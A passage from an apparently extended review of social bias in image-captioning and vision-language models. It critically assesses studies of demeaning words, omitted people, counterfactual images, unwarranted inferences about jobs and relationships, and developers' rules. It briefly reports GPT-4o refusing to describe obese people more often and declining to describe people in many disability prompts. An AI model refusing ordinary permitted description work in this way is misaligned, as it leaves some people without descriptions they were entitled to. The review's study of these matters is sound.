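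Twenty-three types of object passed this test for gender, and 20 passed a similar test for skin tone. VinVL's captions mentioned ties less often for women and dresses less often for men.

The result for ties is more convincing than the result for dresses. In the study's examples, VinVL mentioned ties worn by men but left out ties worn by women in the foreground. The examples for dresses show a man in front and a dress on somebody behind him, and Wang and colleagues accept that leaving out the dress may be right. The regression controls for the dress's size and position but not for who is wearing it.

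The totals of 23 and 20 are weak evidence of how widespread the bias is. With 500 tests at the 95% level, chance alone would produce about 25 positive results. That figure is lower because some types of object had too few pictures to test, but the intervals came from overlapping selections of the same pictures, so they probably understate the uncertainty. The 23 objects are best treated as candidates for a second test on new pictures.

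#### Demeaning words and "girls"

To find demeaning words, Wang and colleagues searched the captions for nouns that a dictionary database marks as offensive and for adjectives that express a judgement about people. Many words have both harmless and offensive meanings, so they counted in three ways. The lowest count includes only words whose meanings are all on the lists, the middle count includes words whose most common meaning is listed, and the highest includes words with any listed meaning.

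| Captions | Lowest count | Middle count | Highest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, human | 13 | 58 | 2,492 |
| COCO, VinVL | 0 | 0 | 977 |
| Conceptual Captions, human | 11 | 37 | 662 |
| Conceptual Captions, VinVL | 7 | 28 | 613 |

By the middle count, VinVL used fewer demeaning words than people did. The researchers attribute this to its plainer, more repetitive captions. In COCO, each picture also has five human captions but only one by VinVL, so people had more chances to use such a word. The study doesn't divide these counts by group, so it doesn't show whether some groups are insulted more often than others.

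The researchers therefore also searched for four insults aimed at particular groups: calling Black men "boys", calling women "girls", calling Black people animals, and mentioning a weapon that isn't in the image when describing a Black person. They found at least one of these in 27 of VinVL's captions for COCO, 45 of its captions for Conceptual Captions, and 178 of the human captions for COCO.

Calling women "girls" was the most common of the four, though Wang and colleagues don't report a separate number for it. They note that this insult may be more frequent because the datasets contain far more pictures of women than of Black people. Dividing the human total of 178 by five gives about 36, compared with 27 for VinVL, so a single human caption was only slightly more likely than one of VinVL's to contain one of these insults.

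Human captioners also sometimes used "female" as a noun, as in "the female walked into the room". Wang and colleagues consider this demeaning because it reduces a woman to one part of her identity. They found it in 33 of the human captions for COCO and in none of VinVL's.

#### People left out

A caption may also omit a person entirely. Wang and colleagues took COCO pictures in which people covered more than a tenth of the image and compared how often each kind of description failed to mention them. The table shows the omission rate for darker-skinned people minus the rate for lighter-skinned people, with 95% margins.

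| Description | Difference in omission rate |
|---|---|
| System labels | .0022 ± .0067 |
| Human captions | .0003 ± .0069 |
| System captions | .0113 ± .0157 |

VinVL's captions left out darker-skinned people 1.1 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people, with a margin of error from 0.4 points less often to 2.7 points more often. None of the three differences is statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the system may be amplifying a harm, since its captions show the largest gap and the human captions the smallest, but the margins overlap so much that this order could easily be due to chance. The data also don't rule out a gap of two points, which would matter in a system that captions millions of pictures.

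### Matching photographs by scene

Lighter- and darker-skinned people appear in somewhat different scenes in COCO, so a difference between their captions may come from the surroundings. To account for this, Zhao and colleagues paired each picture of a darker-skinned person with one of a lighter-skinned person in similar surroundings. To compare the surroundings, they filled in the outline of every person with the picture's average colour and used a neural network to turn the result into a list of numbers. They kept the closest 40% of the pairs, 876 pictures in total.

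To check the match, they trained a classifier to guess the skin-tone group from the masked pictures. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random picture from one group above a random picture from the other, given here as a percentage. Guessing would score 50, and the classifier scored 44.7 ± 9.3, so it could not tell the groups apart by their surroundings.

The researchers first compared the captions' tone using VADER, a program that rates text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). Human captions averaged 0.073 for lighter-skinned people and 0.059 for darker-skinned people. The gap is statistically significant (p = 0.005) but tiny. VADER treats anything between −0.05 and 0.05 as neutral, so both averages are barely positive. The six systems' captions were even more neutral and did not widen the gap.

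The researchers then trained classifiers to guess the skin-tone group from the captions alone. One used a numerical summary of each caption's meaning. The other used only which of 100 common words appeared in the caption, with racial terms removed.

| Captions by | Meaning (AUC) | Vocabulary (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 68.9 ± 3.5 | 61.8 ± 3.8 |
| FC (older) | 55.8 ± 5.7 | 65.9 ± 4.2 |
| Att2in (older) | 55.3 ± 2.5 | 62.8 ± 1.5 |
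| DiscCap (older) | 52.2 ± 2.8 | 63.0 ± 3.2 |
| Transformer (newer) | 54.2 ± 3.1 | 66.0 ± 1.4 |
| AoANet (newer) | 56.3 ± 3.0 | 68.0 ± 1.8 |
| Oscar (newer) | 54.0 ± 2.6 | 64.4 ± 2.8 |

Captions written by people differed noticeably in meaning between the two groups, while the systems' captions differed very little. The captions from all six systems differed slightly more in vocabulary than those written by people. The systems apparently described the same kinds of things for both groups but in somewhat different words.

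Zhao and colleagues conclude that newer systems treat the groups more differently and warn that the bias is likely to grow, but the table supports this only weakly. On average, the newer systems scored about two points higher than the older ones for vocabulary but almost the same for meaning, and their average gap in tone was no larger. Even for vocabulary, the simplest older system, FC, scored about the same as Transformer and higher than Oscar. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Oscar goes against the trend and suggest that its larger and more varied training data may have helped.

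As with the caption-quality scores, the systems' margins of error cover only differences between training runs, not between sets of pictures. The classifiers' test set had only 176 pictures, so chance could move an AUC by roughly eight points in either direction, although testing every system on the same pictures removes some of that error from the comparison.

Because the people were masked during matching, the pairs could differ in clothes, posture, age and gender as well as skin tone. In COCO as a whole, 65% of pictures of darker-skinned people show men, compared with 53% for lighter-skinned people. Words such as "man" and "woman" are among the most common in captions and were not removed, so the classifier may have used gender to guess skin tone. Matching the pairs by gender too would have shown whether it did.

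Separating a caption's bias from the content of the picture is even harder when images aren't matched. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* reports that this collection of web images and text disproportionately links men, and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, with crime and other negative content. That matters for systems trained on the collection, but some of the images may show actual arrests or violence, so the association alone doesn't establish that captions describe similar pictures differently.

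### Generating near-identical pictures

Image generators can show the same scene with a different person in it, which real image collections lack. Researchers call such sets counterfactual images. Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) used about 171,000 of them, made with Stable Diffusion, in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*.

Stable Diffusion draws a picture from a written prompt, and its attention mechanism links each word of the prompt to the parts of the picture that the word influences. If a program reuses those links while changing a few words, such as "white man" to "Black woman", the layout stays much the same and mainly the person changes. Each set of these pictures shows one occupation, such as plumber or surgeon, in every combination of two attributes.

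| Attributes varied | Sets | Pictures per set |
|---|---|---|
| Race (6 groups) and gender (2) | 7,936 | 12 |
| Physical characteristics (5) and gender (2) | 5,052 | 10 |
| Physical characteristics (5) and race (6) | 836 | 30 |

The five physical characteristics are skinny, obese, young, old and tattooed. Howard and colleagues gave the pictures to five open vision-language models, which produced 57 million responses, and gave a smaller selection to GPT-4o. They never mentioned race, gender or body type in the prompts. In one prompt, they asked the models to describe the image in as much detail as possible, which is close to captioning. In others, they asked for a backstory, told the model to pretend to be the person, or asked for five keywords describing the person's characteristics or personality.

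#### Offensive language

Perspective, an automated scoring tool, rated every response from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning how likely it was to be rude or offensive. The researchers then calculated the gap within each set of pictures c:

MaxToxicity(c) = highest toxicity score in c − lowest toxicity score in c

If the responses to the ten pictures of a plumber range from 0.02 to 0.42, the gap is 0.40. The table shows the gap that only one in ten sets of pictures exceeded.

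| Model | Race and gender: description | Race and gender: five characteristics | Body or age and gender: description | Body or age and gender: five characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| LLaVA-13b | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| LLaVA-7b | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
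| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The prompt affected the gap in toxicity scores far more than the choice of model did. When the models described a picture, the gap was at most 0.13 in nine sets out of ten. For comparison, three of the researchers judged 50 responses and found that a score of 0.3 was a good dividing line between inoffensive and potentially offensive text. Large gaps appeared mainly when the prompt demanded a list of characteristics, because the model then had to characterise a person from a picture alone.

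Body size had the largest effect on how toxic the responses were. In the sets with the largest gaps, pictures of obese people drew the most toxic response 60% to 80% of the time, although they made up a fifth of the pictures. In the sets that varied race and gender, pictures of Black people made up a sixth of the total and drew the most toxic response 40% to 50% of the time.

Part of the result for Black people may come from the scoring. When the researchers checked 50 responses that named a person as Black, Perspective's scores matched their judgments less well than in the general sample. It flagged some harmless sentences, including one about a Black police officer with a gun in her holster. Models tend to name race more often for Black people than for white people, so a tool that flags the word "Black" alongside a weapon would widen the gap even when the rest of the text is the same.

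The measure also partly reflects chance, because the models chose words partly at random. Even ten copies of one picture would produce some gap between the highest and lowest scores. That gap grows with the number of pictures, which probably contributes to the larger gaps in the sets of 30.

#### Compliments on looks

Descriptions of people can also differ in how flirtatious they are, which toxicity scores don't measure. Perspective has a separate flirtation score, meant to detect pick-up lines and compliments on someone's appearance, and Howard and colleagues calculated the gap for it in the same way. For plain descriptions in the sets that varied gender, the open models' average gaps ranged from 0.24 to 0.37 for flirtation, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for toxicity. Across the prompts, the most flirtatious responses were mostly about young, skinny and tattooed women.

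The gap in flirtation scores is the study's best evidence of unequal comment on looks in caption-like text, but it needs checking. The researchers compared the toxicity scores with human judgements but did not report doing so for the flirtation scores. If the tool gives any sentence about a woman a higher score, some of the gap would not come from compliments.

The researchers also listed words that a model used at least twice as often for one group as for the others, then asked GPT-4 to pick out the stereotypes. These included "busty", "curvy" and "sassy" for Black women, "lazy" and "unprofessional" for obese Latino people, and "grumpy" but also "wise" for old men. Human annotators agreed that 82% of the words GPT-4 chose were stereotypes, but GPT-4 found only 29% of the words the annotators had marked, so the true lists are probably longer. The lists combine responses to all five prompts,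 including the invented backstories, so they don't show how often a caption would contain such words.

#### Words about competence

Each set shows people doing the same job, so the pictures give no reason to describe some of them as more capable. Howard and colleagues took the answers to the request for five characteristics and counted the words that appear on a published list of competence terms. In all the models, pictures of obese and old people received the fewest of these words. Tattooed men also received few, and GPT-4o used the fewest for them in most occupations. In the sets that varied race and gender, the open models used fewer competence words for Asian, Middle Eastern, Indian and Latino people.

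When a model can give only five keywords, a low count of words about skill may result from the limit rather than a low rating of the person's competence, because each word about the body replaces another word. If a model lists "overweight" for only one of two chefs, it has one fewer place for "skilled" in that chef's description. The same could happen in a short caption, and the person would still lose the professional description. But keyword counts can't be used to estimate how often captions would mention skill, since most captions don't assess it.

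#### Refusals and instructions

When given the same request for five characteristics, GPT-4o refused to answer for 4.0% of the pictures of obese men and 5.9% of those of obese women, compared with 0.6% to 1.5% for the other groups. Howard and colleagues suspect that a safety filter blocks offensive answers. Such a filter lowers the toxicity score but creates another inequality, because some people get no description.

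When the models were asked for characteristics, adding an instruction not to judge people by race, gender, age, build or other physical traits reduced the toxicity gap by 0.16 to 0.21 for InstructBLIP and two of the LLaVA models, but raised it by 0.08 for the smaller LLaVA-Gemma. A similar instruction had little effect on the gap in plain descriptions, which was already small.

#### How well the pictures isolate the cause

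Generated pictures control the scene better than matched photographs, but the generator has biases too. If it draws obese people with messier clothes or sadder faces, a captioning model that describes the clothes and faces accurately will seem biased against obese people. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures may contain such biases.

The study also tested the models on 4,934 real photographs. When BakLLaVA was asked for a person's characteristics, the 90th-percentile toxicity score of its responses was 0.22 for Black women and 0.25 for Black men, compared with 0.15 for white women and 0.16 for white men. LLaVA-13b's scores barely differed, at 0.11 for Black people and 0.10 for white people. The photographs had no labels for body size, so the effect of body size, which was the largest in the generated pictures, remains untested on real ones.

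A newer method edits only the face in a real photograph, leaving clothes, posture and background unchanged. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) uses this method to vary race and gender, and includes a small trial with androgynous faces. The study tests multiple-choice answers rather than captions, and editing only the face can't show how a model treats different bodies.

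Howard and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so the rates they found may not hold for the assistants of late 2026. The difference between prompts is more likely to persist in newer models, because characterising a stranger still requires more than a picture can show.

### Mood when the prompt suggests a disability

Users sometimes tell an assistant something about the person in a picture before asking for a description. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) tested how mentioning a possible disability affects the description. They gave 15 models 200 generated pictures of people at work and in everyday activities. One prompt asked for a description of the person, and nine others asked for a description "considering they may have" a certain kind of disability, such as a hearing, mobility or mental health condition.

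In the study's main example, a person works at a computer in a tidy office. The neutral description calls the workspace calm and professional. When the prompt suggests a mental health condition, the description of the same picture calls the person "seemingly withdrawn and tense" and the dim lighting a possible sign of emotional strain.

A language model then compared each pair of descriptions and judged whether the second added speculation. It found added speculation in 94.3% of pairs for Gemma-3-4B, 40.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 39.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36.8% for Grok 4. Outright stereotypes were much rarer, at about 10% or less for every model. Panda and colleagues report that annotators with experience of disability validated these judgements. But the judging model was given only the two texts, not the picture, so it could detect an added mood but not whether the person's face supported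 it.

GPT-4o had the lowest rate of added speculation, 2.7%, but it fully or partly declined to describe the person in 41.7% of cases. Caution also led to missing descriptions of obese people.

The study also reports that the descriptions became at least 5% less positive in tone in 26% to 86% of pairs, depending on the model. This is weaker evidence of bias because the tone scores came from VADER, which rates individual words. A description that merely repeats "disorder" from the prompt may score lower without being less respectful.

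The prompts are leading, since they ask the model to consider a disability that the picture doesn't show. A careful answer would describe the scene just as before, but most of the models often failed to do that. The results cover only disabilities suggested in words, and a model might write quite differently about someone whose wheelchair or white cane is visible.

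## Speculation about jobs, relationships and origins

People who caption photographs often add details that the photograph can't show. Van Miltenburg demonstrated this in 2016 with a Flickr30K picture of a blonde woman and a bald man with crossed arms, standing indoors and looking at each other. Only one of the five captions describes just what is visible. Two others describe the woman's boss scolding or criticising her, another describes a manager talking to an employee about job performance, and the last describes two employees talking about work.

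The researchers who collected the captions had told the workers nothing about the background of the pictures and believed the captions would therefore contain only information from the images. Van Miltenburg's examples show that people who don't know the background may make one up.

Van Miltenburg calls such statements unwarranted inferences because they rely on assumptions about the world that go beyond the picture. A reader can identify them from a single caption, unlike unequal mention of race or looks.

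### Where reasonable inference ends

Nearly every caption involves some inference. A photograph can't show a cyclist moving, but "a man rides a bicycle" is a fair description because his posture leaves little room for another explanation. An inference is reasonable when the visible evidence makes it much more likely than the alternatives, and unwarranted when the evidence fits several explanations and the captioner picks one based on what such people usually do.

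Doctors, pharmacists, chemists and students in laboratory classes all wear white coats, so a white coat supports only "a person in a white coat". A stethoscope and a hospital bed would make a medical job likely, but they would not distinguish a doctor from a nurse. One useful check is to imagine the same scene with a person of another gender or race. If the caption would change from "doctor" to "nurse", it depends on the person's gender or race. A system that called everyone in a white coat a doctor would pass this check, but its captions would still be guesses.

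A woman holding a baby could be the mother, an aunt, a childminder or a friend. "Mother" may be the most likely, but that judgment comes from general knowledge about women and babies, which readers of the caption also have. The caption "a woman holding a baby" lets them make the same guess and know that they are guessing.

A legible badge on a uniform is evidence about the particular person wearing it. If the badge reads "paramedic", the caption "a paramedic" is reasonable, though quoting the badge would be safer because the uniform could be a costume. A badge that gives only the name of a hospital supports a statement about where the person works, but not about what job they do. If the caption mentions a badge that the person isn't wearing, the badge is a hallucination.

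What a viewer can reasonably infer from a picture also depends on what the viewer knows. Van Miltenburg and colleagues describe a photograph taken in the Tuileries Garden in Paris, with the Luxor Obelisk and the Arc de Triomphe in view. Three Dutch writers referred to the location or its monuments, and one correctly named the garden. An American writer thought the picture showed the Washington Monument. The Dutch writers used visible evidence that others could not interpret, so careful annotators may disagree about whether a statement goes beyond what the picture shows.

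### Guesses in human captions

After inspecting part of Flickr30K, van Miltenburg sorted the unwarranted inferences into six categories.

| Category | What the picture shows | What the writer added |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | A man and a woman facing each other | He is scolding her |
| Ethnicity | A dark-skinned person, with no sign of the country | The person is African-American |
| Event | People sitting in a gym | They are watching a game |
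| Goal | A man fastening a climbing harness | He wants to have some fun |
| Relation | An older person with children | The person is their parent |
| Status or occupation | A man in a workshop | He is a graphics designer |

The relation category includes descriptions of small children as siblings, men and women as lovers, and groups of young people as friends. In the ethnicity category, writers called people who looked Asian "Chinese" or "Japanese". Such labels can assign a nationality based on a face, which makes them riskier than a broad description of appearance.

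Guesses about goals could also reveal a stereotype indirectly. Psychologists have found that people tend to explain behaviour more often when it doesn't fit their stereotype of a group. If captions gave reasons for women's climbing but not for men's, that would suggest the writers found women climbers surprising. Van Miltenburg raised the general possibility but didn't test it.

#### Finding the cases

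Van Miltenburg found examples mainly by reading captions in a purpose-built browser tool. It showed each picture beside its captions, and users could browse the collection in order or at random. Another method is to label each word's part of speech with a program, then list the adjectives that most often accompany a given noun.

A third method uses the links between phrases in Flickr30K Entities. Van Miltenburg built a network from these links and used a clustering program to group expressions for similar things, which makes unusual wording stand out. For instance, one cluster contains many descriptions of beards, along with the oddly indirect "red facial hair".

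These methods help a researcher find suspicious phrases, but a person still has to compare the phrases with the pictures. Van Miltenburg's examples show that the guesses occur and what forms they take, but neither the examples nor the methods show what share of the captions contain them.

#### The same guesses in Dutch and German

In 2017, van Miltenburg and colleagues compared Dutch and German image captions with the English ones and found unwarranted inferences throughout the Dutch and German captions. Writers often described a woman with an infant as the infant's mother. For one picture, writers in all three languages suggested that an older woman was the grandmother. The researchers gave no counts for this comparison either, so it can't show whether writers in one language speculated more than those in another.

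The most extreme example came from a German writer, who described two airline stewards in trouser suits as well-dressed lesbians. The researchers expect several captions per picture to dilute such oddities. Extra captions will not help with common guesses, because if four out of five writers call a woman the mother, the guess looks better supported than it would with one caption.

### How the habit passes to captioning systems

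A captioning system learns to predict the words people wrote, including their guesses. Suppose half the captions of women with babies say "mother", and the rest are split among "woman", "lady" and "girl". The system will learn that "mother" is the most probable word for such pictures. If it always chooses the most probable word, it will call nearly every woman with a baby a mother. Scoring can reinforce this, because a caption that repeats the writers' guess matches the reference captions better than one that leaves it out.

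Earlier researchers had complained that speculation made captions inaccurate and inconsistent. Van Miltenburg thinks consistent speculation is the greater danger. Random guesses would largely cancel out, but a widespread stereotype leads many writers to make the same guess, and a captioning system can learn that guess as a regular feature of the pictures.

The design of captioning systems makes unwarranted speculation harder to correct. Scholars of art and library science divide the description of a picture into levels, from the visible objects up to their relationships and meaning. A system like Show and Tell learns to go straight from the picture to the sentence, so it has no separate stage at which a developer could keep "a man and a woman" and remove "her boss". Van Miltenburg proposes that future systems learn separate representations for what is visible and for what people expect.

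Van Miltenburg also proposes training on captions in several languages, so that a system relies less on what stands out to people in one country. This could reduce the use of "African-American" for people outside the United States. The later comparison suggests it would do little to prevent guesses that a woman is a mother or grandmother, since writers in all three languages made them.

Van Miltenburg does not recommend deleting the guesses from the data, because that would make the captions less typical of how people describe pictures, and some systems have to interpret human captions as well as write them. It helps such a system to treat "baseball player" as probably referring to a man, even though a caption writer shouldn't assume this.

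### An automated search for unsupported words

Wang and colleagues tried to automatically detect unsupported words in captions by VinVL, the system they also tested for unequal description. Their program flagged any caption that contained a word of the following kinds.

| Kind of word | How the program identified it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not visually checkable | Word lists | "Relax", which has no distinctive look, unlike "lie down" |
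| Too specific | Comparison with a broader human label | "Apple" when the label is "fruit" |
| Not in the picture | No match among the human labels | "Gun" when nobody has labelled one |

The list of adjectives that can't be checked visually covers attractiveness, ethnicity, judgement, mood, occupation or social group, relation and state. These overlap heavily with van Miltenburg's categories. The human captions again served as the standard for Conceptual Captions.

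The program flagged 65% of the captions for COCO pictures (11,328 of 17,360) and 79% of those for Conceptual Captions (11,539 of 14,560). Of the COCO cases, 68% involved apparent hallucinations, or things that appeared to be absent from the picture, 23% involved words that can't be checked visually, and 9% involved words that were too specific. If each flagged caption counts as one case, words that can't be checked visually affected about 15% of all the COCO captions.

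#### Ranking the likely stereotypes

Most flagged words have nothing to do with stereotypes. To find those that might, Wang and colleagues gave each word a score based on how closely it was linked to a social group:

score(word) = the highest value, over all groups, of P(group, word) − P(group) · P(word)

P(group, word) is the probability that the group and the word occur together, and P(group) · P(word) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. Suppose women appear in 30% of pictures and the word "baby" applies to 4%. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together in 1.2% of pictures. If they actually occur together in 2%, the score for women is 0.02 − 0.012 = 0.008.

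The researchers kept words that scored above 0.005. In this example, "baby" would pass the threshold, but "apple" would not if it appeared equally often with everyone. The researchers then ranked the remaining cases by how often the system used each word wrongly, because a repeated error is more likely than an isolated one to come from a stereotype.

The formula excludes rare words, because a group and a word can't occur together more often than the word occurs at all. A word that applies to fewer than 0.5% of pictures (fewer than 87 in the COCO set) can never reach the threshold. A job title such as "surgeon" could therefore drop out of the ranking even if the system used it only for men.

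#### Why the totals are too high

Wang and colleagues describe the 65% and 79% as overinclusive upper bounds. A person who knows the relevant history and context has to decide whether a stereotype explains a wrong word, and no program can do that reliably. Many of the flagged words are also correct. If the people who labelled a picture missed a cup, a caption that mentions it will appear to contain a hallucination.

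The test also produces false alarms because its dictionary database classifies "couple" as a kind of "group" and "street" as a kind of "road", so these ordinary words often counted as too specific. The figure for Conceptual Captions is probably higher partly because each picture has only one human caption for comparison, which leaves out most of what is visible.

The 79% also doesn't reflect any mistake that VinVL shared with the human captions. The study doesn't break the totals down by gender or race, so it's unclear from them whether the system speculated more about some groups than others.

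### Which roles models assign

Three studies directly compare the guesses that vision-language models from 2023 and 2024 make about different groups. They rely mainly on questions that suggest possible answers, and none reports how often the models invent a job for a woman or a man in an ordinary caption.

#### The same scene with four different people

Kathleen Fraser and Svetlana Kiritchenko used the image generator Midjourney to make the PAIRS pictures for *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*. The set has 50 scenes, each in four versions showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. In twenty scenes, the person could have either of two jobs, one that mostly men do and one that mostly women do. For example, a person in scrubs could be a doctor or a nurse.

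The researchers asked four open models which of the two jobs each person had and told them to choose only one. They scored the male-dominated job as 1, the female-dominated job as −1, and a refusal or any other answer as 0. Every model's average score was higher for men than for women, and all four differences were statistically significant. All four models tended to call men in scrubs doctors and women in scrubs nurses. The models also tended to call men with headsets system administrators and women with headsets receptionists.

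Fraser and Kiritchenko count a model as unbiased if it responds that the picture doesn't contain enough information, or if it gives the same mix of answers for all four people. Answers that meet the second standard can still be guesses, as with the white coat.

Another twenty scenes showed everyday activities such as cooking or riding a bus, with questions about social status. Three of the four models tended to give white people the higher-status answers, but the difference was significant in only two. When asked whether a person lived in the inner city or the suburbs, all four models placed white people in the suburbs more often. Differences were small and mixed on questions about education and about who was a boss or an employee.

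The last ten scenes allowed both a criminal and an innocent interpretation. For example, a person near a window could be a burglar or the homeowner. On the either-or questions, no model treated Black and white people significantly differently. When the researchers then gave the models six open-ended prompts about the same scenes, they found clear bias against Black men or Black women in three of the ten.

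The clearest case was a person in an orange jumpsuit beside a chain-link fence. All four models used words about crime or prison for the Black man, three did so for the white man, and none did for the white woman. In two other scenes, when the person was Black, one model mentioned a gun that wasn't there. But when the person wore a ski mask, another model described only the white man as a criminal.

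These open-ended prompts are closer to captioning than the either-or questions, but only one of the six asked for a plain description. The others asked for stories, first-person accounts or keywords about how Americans see people like the one pictured. The researchers analysed all the text together, so the results don't show how often plain descriptions mentioned prison.

The pictures may also be less ambiguous than intended. Lan and colleagues, who reused PAIRS, gave each picture a single label and found the task straightforward. They labelled the person in uniform beside an aeroplane a pilot, although the scene was meant to fit a flight attendant equally well. Either the uniform looked like a pilot's, or the researchers made the kind of assumption the pictures were designed to expose. Other papers have reused the questions too, including *LVLM-Compress-Bench* (2025), which tests how shrinking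 a model affects its behaviour.

#### Traits, skills and jobs without evidence

Girrbach and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, used real photographs and tried to choose ones with no evidence of a job. They had a separate model screen 204,671 pictures for recognisable occupations, then selected 5,000 in which it found none, balanced between women and men. They asked 22 open models about 20 personality traits, 21 skills and 40 occupations, with "yes", "no" or "unsure" as the possible answers.

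"Unsure" was the sensible answer, since a photograph can't show whether someone is humble or works well under pressure. On average, model families chose it for only 9% to 31% of the questions. The researchers compared the average probability of "yes" for women and men, and counted a trait, skill or job as biased if the difference was significant.

Every model showed a gender difference on more than 65% of the traits. The models associated "moody", "arrogant", "stubborn" and "irritable" more with men, but also "humble". Among the skills, they associated leading and working under pressure more with men, and communicating effectively, multitasking and planning more with women. The jobs most strongly associated with men included construction worker and carpenter, and those most strongly associated with women included nurse, secretary and receptionist.

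These percentages measure how widespread the differences are, not how large. With so many photographs, even a small difference in probability is counted if it is consistent. The screening removed only evidence of occupations, so clothes, make-up and settings could still have differed between the women and the men. A model that assigns a slightly higher probability to "yes" for "nurse" when the person is a woman might never use the word in a caption.

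Girrbach and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in five of the models. Their training penalty was:

L = | p(yes) − 0.5 | + | p(no) − 0.5 |

The table gives the average share of traits, skills and jobs that still showed a significant gender difference, and the change in score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding. LoRA trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. Prompt tuning trains a short string of numbers that goes in front of every question.

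| Method | Traits | Skills | Jobs | Change on MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 86% | 48% | 56% | |
| Written instruction not to judge by appearance | 80% | 40% | 41% | −10.9% |
| LoRA | 56% | 22% | 38% | −9.6% |
| Retraining the whole language model | 38% | 18% | 29% | −24.0% |
| Prompt tuning | 14% | 2% | 15% | −59.2% |

Prompt tuning removed most of the differences but badly damaged the models. The researchers recommend LoRA or full retraining as a compromise, although both increased bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which was initially the least biased of the five models.

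The penalty encourages equal treatment more than caution. It is zero when "yes" and "no" each have a probability of one half, which means "unsure" has a probability of zero. A perfectly trained model would therefore choose between "yes" and "no" at random. In the researchers' examples, training instead made all three answers about equally likely, so "unsure" became somewhat more likely than before. A penalty that directly rewarded "unsure" would better teach a model not to speculate.

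#### Changing the gender in a picture

*GenderBias-VL* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested far more jobs. It generated pictures of people in 177 occupations and used an editing program to change each person's gender. It then paired similar jobs that differ in how many women do them, such as chief executive and executive secretary, and asked models to choose between the two. This produced 34,581 pairs of questions, with the original picture in one question and the edited version in the other.

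Unlike the other two studies, this one treats one answer as correct, namely the job named in the instruction that produced the picture. It measures how much a change of gender affects the probability of that answer. For a pair consisting of a male-dominated job m and a female-dominated job f, the bias is:

B = 0.5 × [bias(m) − bias(f)]

Here bias(m) is the average probability of the correct answer for men minus that for women, in pictures of job m, and bias(f) is the same difference in pictures of job f. Suppose a model recognises a chief executive with probability 0.8 for a man and 0.5 for a woman, and an executive secretary with probability 0.6 for a man and 0.8 for a woman. The differences are 0.3 and −0.2, so B is 0.25.

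Across 15 open models, the average size of the bias was 3.09 percentage points, and 9.25 points in the 50 most biased pairs for each model. The largest biases in single models were 37 points for dentist and dental hygienist, in InternLM-XComposer2, and 34 points for chief executive and executive secretary, in mPLUG-Owl2.

The low overall average partly reflects models that couldn't do the task. LLaVA-1.5-7B had a bias of 1.85 points, but its accuracy was 52%, barely better than chance, and depended almost entirely on the order of the two options. If a model always picks the first option, its answers will hardly change with gender. The five models with accuracy above 70% had average biases of about 4 to 7 points. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models become more biased as they become more capable, but some of that trend may come from weak models answering by position.

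The main version of the question is especially leading because it names the person's gender, as in "What is the male's occupation in this image?" When the researchers used "person" instead, InternLM-XComposer2's average bias was 7.2 points, compared with 6.3 when the question named the gender, so the picture was enough to produce the effect. When they greyed out the person and left the gender in the question, the bias was still 5.4 points. Across the models, the jobs that showed bias from pictures were largely those that showed it from words (a correlation of 0.77), which fits the idea that the language model supplies much of the stereotype.

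For some pairs, the pictures apparently gave the models little evidence of which occupation was shown. In the most biased result for lawyer and legal secretary, accuracy was only 53%, yet changing the gender shifted the answer by 30 points. As in other studies with generated pictures, biases in the image generator could also affect the results. Xiao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Google's Gemini-Pro on only ten highly biased pairs, where Gemini-Pro's bias was nearly three times GPT-4o's.

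### Developers' rules

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (September 2023) named this problem "ungrounded inference", meaning conclusions about people that neither the image nor the user's text justifies. One example is answering "what job does she have?" when the image doesn't contain enough information to tell. Because the definition includes the user's text, a caption can justifiably call a woman a "mother" if the user writes "this is my sister with her newborn".

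Testers found that early versions of GPT-4V often produced stereotypes when asked to choose between several options and explain the choice. When they asked it to advise a woman in a picture, it focused on her body weight. In response, OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests. If asked about the personality type of someone in a photograph, it was supposed to give only a short apology. The model refused every such request in OpenAI's internal test.

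That test measured how a model responds when asked to guess. A model could pass it and still volunteer that someone is a nurse when a user asks only for a description of a photograph. OpenAI called its approach conservative and hoped the model could later answer questions about people in low-risk situations. The company also left open whether models should infer gender, race or emotions from pictures at all.

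OpenAI's 2024 *GPT-4o System Card* still listed ungrounded inference among the risks the company had evaluated, although the new safety work focused on the model's audio abilities.

Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers that was current in November 2026, states that Claude refuses to name people in images. The guide also warns against sensitive image analysis without human oversight, but it gives no instruction about guessing a person's job, family ties or nationality. A ban on naming people doesn't cover these guesses, since a caption can describe two strangers as "a nurse and her son" without identifying either of them.

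Anthropic's *Usage policy update* of 2025 keeps restrictions on profiling and biometric monitoring in its rules on law enforcement. Those rules apply to customers' use of the company's models, so they could forbid a police force from using Claude to profile people in photographs, but they don't cover how Claude words an ordinary caption.

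## Stereotypes in the rest of the sentence, and how models amplify them

A caption can get a person's gender right and invent no job or family tie, yet still contain words that come from a stereotype. In an example from *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021), an ordinary captioning system described a picture as "a man and a baby elephant standing in the water". The Equalizer, which learns to base gendered words on the person's appearance, described the same picture as "a woman in a bikini standing next to a dog". This caption corrected the gender but introduced other errors, which Wang and Russakovsky attribute to the person's gender.

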